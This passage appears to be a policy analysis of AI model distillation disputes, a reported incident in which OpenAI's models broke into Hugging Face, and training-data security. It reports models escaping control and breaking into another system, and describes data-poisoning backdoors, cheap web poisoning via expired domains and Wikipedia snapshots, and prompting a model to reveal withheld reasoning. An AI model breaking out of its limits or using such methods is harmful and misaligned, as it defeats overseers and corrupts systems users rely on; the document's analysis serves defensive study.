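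The US government has made the same accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, described industrial-scale Chinese campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as ASIS International reported. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but he didn't explain the basis for the accusation.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the Commerce Department's order kept it offline from 12 to 30 June, so it had been available for only about 25 days when Kratsios made that last accusation. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected around 17 million answers in that time, but it would have had very little time to train on them. If Kratsios is right, Fable probably shaped only the last stage of K3's training, and K3's other abilities came from Moonshot's own work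 or from older models.

The government went further in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the Chinese government directed the extraction, and "likely" shows that the agencies were not certain even of awareness.

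The agencies also argued that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but the published figures don't establish that. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be well under 1% of the total. Volume is a poor measure, because a small amount of excellent data late in training can matter a lot, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. But a company that relied mainly on distillation would still need to build a strong model first, and Moonshot describes K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters. Distillation probably saves these companies months and a lot of money without being the main reason they can compete.

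### What China and other critics answer

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment on Kratsios's claim before CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, published its story.

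The two sides agree that distillation is often legitimate. The American complaint is about permission, since the accounts were fraudulent and the use broke the companies' terms. The ministry's argument that the technique is neutral doesn't answer that complaint, but its objection that evidence is missing is fair for some of the accusations. Whether breaking a website's terms amounts to theft is a separate legal question. The OECD uses the phrase "model theft" in the title of its incident entry, although nobody took a model.

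American AI companies are also poorly placed to make this complaint. They trained their models largely on other people's writing, art and code, mostly without asking or paying, and many of those people are suing them. In his July article, Johnson therefore thought it hard to say where policymakers should draw the line. Reading public web pages is different from creating thousands of fake customer accounts. But someone whose book was used to train a model without permission may not think the difference matters much, and a law that protects only the AI companies' outputs would be hard to defend to them.

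### Why secure weights don't stop it

OpenAI said in its September statement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that the operators had manipulated their conversations with the model to make it reveal reasoning it was supposed to withhold, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

Even RAND's higher security levels would have made little difference, because a distiller copies a model using the answers that the company sells and doesn't need its weights. A company can stop distillation completely only by cutting off all outside users, as the SL5 draft would.

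Companies rely on other defences instead. OpenAI says it closes thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and shuts down whole networks of accounts when it finds them. It also uses six AI models as mock attackers to test whether its systems can tell a distiller from a customer. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, shares warning signs with other companies, and checks more carefully who signs up through its programmes for students, security researchers and startups.

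Unlike weight security, these defences mainly burden customers. A two-person rule for copying weights inconveniences a few engineers, but hiding the model's reasoning makes it harder for every customer to see why it gave an answer, and stricter identity checks may turn away an honest student. Resellers can also get around the defences. If a company bans a network of 20,000 accounts, the reseller can start opening new ones the same day.

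A rival that can get most of what it wants through distillation has less reason to attempt a risky theft of the weights. If American companies get much better at stopping distillation, theft will become more attractive, so they ought to strengthen their defenses against both at the same time.

### What Washington has done about distillation

The September advisory recommended that companies improve detection, share more information with each other, and change a model's responses when they suspect distillation. Companies don't have to follow this advice. Changing responses could hurt legitimate customers whom a company suspects by mistake.

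H.R. 8283, a House bill, deals directly with model extraction. It will expire with all other unpassed bills if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. When OpenAI published its account of the mass bans in November, it was still asking Congress for legislation and stronger export controls.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came out in October (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored it with George Whitesides, the California Democrat who later helped launch the AI safety caucus. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by people and organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would also host a roundtable of officials and companies to develop standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

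NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. This definition may be the most useful part of the bill, since nearly everyone in the dispute accepts some distillation and objects to some. The four-country limit makes the definition easier to agree on, but the standards would not cover, for example, an American startup that did what MiniMax allegedly did.

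Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the bill, is worried about wasted investment. He thinks China would rather stay six to twelve months behind, copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, and overtake the United States once American investment falters. It is plausible that China would prefer to follow and copy, but harder to believe that it would then overtake, because a company that has only ever followed would suddenly have to do the original research itself. Whitesides, a Democratic sponsor, gave a safety reason, that each month of delay is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Support for securing weights similarly comes from different camps with different reasons.

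Garbarino and Moolenaar call for penalties in their November report, where one of the five groups of recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". That group takes up only about one of the roughly twelve pages of recommendations, and none of the five headings mentions protecting American weights.

Penalties may not achieve much against companies that do little business in the United States. They would have to threaten access to American chips, cloud services or customers, and some of the accused have already lost part of that access. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. According to the chairmen, NIST still rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

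The accusations also added to the dispute over open weights, because Kimi K3 is an open model. OpenAI had complained to Congress about distillation, but it also signed the July letter against "premature restrictions" on open models just after the White House accused Moonshot, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* pointed out. These positions are consistent if the government punishes copying without restricting the publication of open models, but punishing the copier doesn't remove a distilled model from circulation once it is available for download.

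### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The incident with the greatest political effect so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights. The politicians who responded were mostly worried about models escaping human control, and their proposals reflect that.

Within days, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) also describes a bill from Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set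 safety rules. Such a pause would make weight security more important, because a foreign laboratory could steal the paused model and continue developing it.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent tests, including tests of whether models can escape a sandbox (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). California sued OpenAI in November. By early December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies weren't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

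A company could meet most of these demands without reducing the number of employees who can copy the weights, as is also true of OpenAI's own requests to California.

Congress's interest in the weights themselves has followed new capabilities more closely than incidents. Banks and Grassley sent their nine questions about Chinese espionage three weeks after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos showed what a stolen model might do. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act already included a duty to report stolen weights, a month before news of the break-in. The July bill set a shorter deadline, but its sponsors introduced it only two days after the news broke, so the incident had little time to influence the text.

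## Training data: protection from theft and tampering, and demands for disclosure

Most of the pledges and laws on weight security leave out training data, partly because it is harder to guard. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its data comes from millions of websites and thousands of people, many of whom work for other companies. The data also needs protection from saboteurs, who may be able to tamper with it without breaking into anything.

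### A larger file with a smaller secret inside

Developers often plan on about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. By that rule, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token. That is 40 times the size of the weights, and copying it over a 1-gigabit connection would take more than a week, compared with 4.4 hours for the weights.

A thief has little reason to take all of a company's training data, since most of the text is on the public web. The valuable part is what the company paid people to write. Suppose it has 100,000 expert tasks, each with a reference answer and a marking scheme, at 12 kilobytes per task. Those 1.2 gigabytes would take about 10 seconds to copy. Even under RAND's strictest limit on outgoing data, 400 kilobytes an hour, copying them would take only 125 days, compared with about 570 years for the weights.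 The thief would still have to train a model on the data.

Much of this valuable data originates outside the developer's own systems. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimated that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, the work of producing and labelling training data. Mercor, one of the main suppliers, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to an October 2026 article on 凤凰网. One of them described joining several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading standards. Her managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training.

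That secrecy limits what any one worker can reveal. However, the supplier knows who its customers are and what they ordered, so an intruder there may learn about several rival developers at once.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Poisoning means planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The developer may miss the backdoor in testing because the model otherwise behaves normally.

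Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the data ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens at the standard 20 tokens per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

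The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant a successful attack, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic is:

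- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

Making a model babble is fairly harmless, and the largest model tested was about 77 times smaller than a trillion-parameter one. Nobody has publicly shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. But two further experiments make the result more worrying. In one, the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. In both, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

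Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them. They add that researchers know less about the practicality of this attack than about that of poisoning web pages. One Mercor contractor had to pass an AI-run interview and a background check and install monitoring software. A well-prepared spy could probably pass those checks, though they might catch a careless fraud.

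### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its ten recommended practices include:

- recording where each piece of data came from and every later change to it, in a log that nobody can secretly edit
- calculating a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
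- having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version digitally
- encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing
- sorting data by sensitivity and limiting who can reach each class

The agencies also describe how cheaply someone can poison web data. Some datasets are lists of links, and some of the web addresses may have expired. An attacker who buys those addresses can replace the original content. Buying enough addresses to poison the data costs roughly $1,000 for many such datasets, and as little as $60 for some. An attacker can also make malicious edits to Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, which many developers download, so that editors have no time to undo them. One analysis found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

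Hashes work well against the first method, because a developer can discard any page that no longer matches the original, but they don't detect poisoning that happened before the hash was calculated. The general web has no trusted original to compare with, so the agencies suggest relying on material that appears on many separate sites. They also advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it. This is not very realistic for frontier developers, who rely on enormous amounts of web data, and the agencies concede that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor".

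The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That advice looks weaker since Souly and colleagues found, five months later, that 20 times more clean data made almost no difference. They did find that further training on clean data alone gradually weakened the German backdoor. The order of the training data may therefore matter more than the total amount, though they tested too few cases to say how much.

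None of this guidance binds AI companies. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI, and devote only a few paragraphs to companies that build large models. A customer such as the Defense Department could require similar measures in its contracts.

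The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft House bill from June, would set up a centre at NIST to evaluate and improve defences against data leakage, model tampering, supply chain attacks and other threats. The centre would support voluntary standards with a budget of $20 million a year. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, and governments could not use information that companies give it to regulate those companies. That protection might encourage a developer to disclose a poisoned dataset, but the bill would not require developers to check their training data for tampering. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the EU, where companies that sign the code of practice agree to do this.

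### What has leaked from the suppliers

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, had left confidential instructions for customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with a link could open. The customers included Google, Meta and xAI.

A supplier can also become a risk without any leak, because hashing and encryption don't help when a competitor buys a stake in the company that holds the keys. That same month, Meta took a large stake in Scale. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's biggest customer, then planned to leave because rival laboratories feared that their technical plans would reach Meta.

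The worst known breach hit Mercor in late March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library for connecting software to AI services. They then published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that collected passwords and keys. The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but they affected thousands of companies, including Mercor.

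Court filings and the hackers' own claims put the haul at about four terabytes:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Source code for Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes |
| User database | 211 gigabytes |
| Recorded video interviews and identity documents | About 3 terabytes |

None of these is a training dataset. The developers worried more about their methods for choosing data, instructing labellers and planning training, which the attackers may also have learned. That would be a theft of algorithmic insights as much as of data. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reported that Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of what was exposed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The breach also helped the unauthorised users who got into Mythos Preview less than two weeks later.

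The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Meta had still not returned in July. By then investors were discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach, but these figures suggest that AI developers will tolerate serious security failures by a supplier they need.

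Legal pressure came mostly from the contractors. On 1 April, one of those affected filed a class action alleging that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. Privacy law gives people a claim when a company loses their Social Security numbers, but a developer whose supplier loses its training methods has to rely on its contract and on trade secret law, and the public may never hear about the loss.

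Data from ordinary users can leak too. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real ChatGPT prompts to show that people read users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contain sensitive personal information. The article is evidence of a security problem as well as a privacy one, because someone with access to the chats let a journalist see them.

### American data for Chinese models

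Some of the data that American politicians want to keep from China is legally for sale. Garbarino and Moolenaar's joint inquiry examined where Chinese open-weight models get their data and training, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The inquiry found that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains" Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report.

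Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cautions that this estimate covers data labelling broadly, with no separate figure for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. If each leading American laboratory spends roughly $1 billion, the six Chinese laboratories together spend about half as much as one American laboratory, which still buys a lot of expert work.

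*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists four suppliers reported to have Chinese customers: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, objected that such companies also work for the Pentagon, and said companies seeking government contracts should not help firms the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in December 2026 the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, also criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive replied that these customers bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Mercor was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year in June, so 1% would be $20 million, or 4% of the Forbes total. If both figures are right, other suppliers make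 nearly all the sales. But Mercor may want a larger share. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes its plans to open an office in Asia to seek clients, including Chinese developers.

Better security would not stop these sales, because they are not theft. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to China, but a lawyer's model answer to a legal question isn't that kind of data. Hovde, the policy director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to monitor the sector, including foreign investment that could give competitors access to valuable American data. Monitoring seems a sensible start, because nobody has published good evidence of how much these purchases improve Chinese models.

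### Laws that require companies to reveal more

Nearly everyone who wants new rules for model weights wants companies to keep the weights secret, but some of the strongest demands about training data are for disclosure. Authors, artists and publishers want to know whether developers used their work, because it is hard to sue or ask for payment without knowing. Privacy regulators want companies to tell people how they use personal information. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Before the service could return, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and give people a way to object.

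Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their data.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California, Assembly Bill 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
| What they must publish | A summary on an official template, covering the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, and any use of customer or synthetic data | A "high-level summary", including the datasets' sources or owners, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material |
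| Start | August 2025; models already on sale have until August 2027 | January 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None specified; the state would have to use its general consumer law |

The EU requirement reaches further than the EU's rules on weight security, because it also applies to less capable models and to open-weight ones.

Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. In late December 2025, xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it would take the company's trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak. The law has no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets a company redact them from its safety framework. California requires developers to publish a description of their training data, but not of how they protect it from theft.

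### Whether a summary can satisfy both sides

Copyright holders and developers mostly care about different data. Copyright holders ask about books, articles and pictures that developers collected from other people. Developers have most to lose from revealing the material they commissioned, how they filtered their data, and the proportions in which they mixed it. A summary can list the main sources without revealing any of that to rivals. The EU template does this fairly well, since it asks for the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content but not for how developers filtered or mixed the data.

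The summary satisfies copyright holders less well. A newspaper can look for its domain on the list. If the summary mentions a large collection of pirated texts, a novelist whose book was in it may learn that the developer used the collection, but not whether it contained her book. Someone with a small website outside the top 10% can't tell from the summary whether the developer used the site.

Naming a source can also help its owner sue, which gives developers another reason not to disclose it. This is a weaker argument against disclosure than trade secrecy. The security objection deserves more attention, because a list of heavily used domains shows an attacker where to plant material to poison the data, and an expired domain can cost very little to buy. But an attacker could guess most of the big sites anyway, and a developer could reduce the risk by publishing the list only after training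 and checking hashes before reusing the data.

Supervised access to the training data would settle more of these disputes than a longer summary. In a 2024 copyright case, OpenAI agreed to let the suing authors' lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a room where they could not bring recording devices. But that inspection came about through a lawsuit, which most writers can't afford. It would be cheaper for an independent body to search the data on request and report only whether it contains a particular work.

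The provenance records that the NSA and its partners recommend would help with both tampering and disclosure. A company that logs the origin of every file can trace a poisoned document and check whether it used a given book. Regulators with either concern would probably favor such records, though a company expecting lawsuits may not want to create evidence that could be used against it.

### Weaker agreement than on weights

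Of the training data issues, protection from tampering comes closest to the level of agreement on securing weights. Security agencies from four countries recommend it, China's AI safety framework also covers poisoned data, and no company argues for the freedom to train on sabotaged data. But the agreement is only on the aim, since nobody has an equivalent of RAND's levels that would let a developer promise to stop a particular class of poisoner. Thiergart's task force doesn't know how to detect the most skilled poisoners.

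Protecting training data from theft has much less support as a separate goal. Official texts that mention stolen data usually list it with weights, as in Latta's antitrust amendment and the EU's recital on servers and datasets. The strongest rules in force on training data require companies to disclose it.

The copyright dispute probably explains some of this. Many of the people who wrote to the White House in 2025 thought AI companies had stolen their training data, and would be unlikely to welcome a law that helps the companies protect it. Sponsors of a weight-security bill can avoid the dispute by leaving training data out. The FRONTIER Act omits it from the list of thefts that companies must report.
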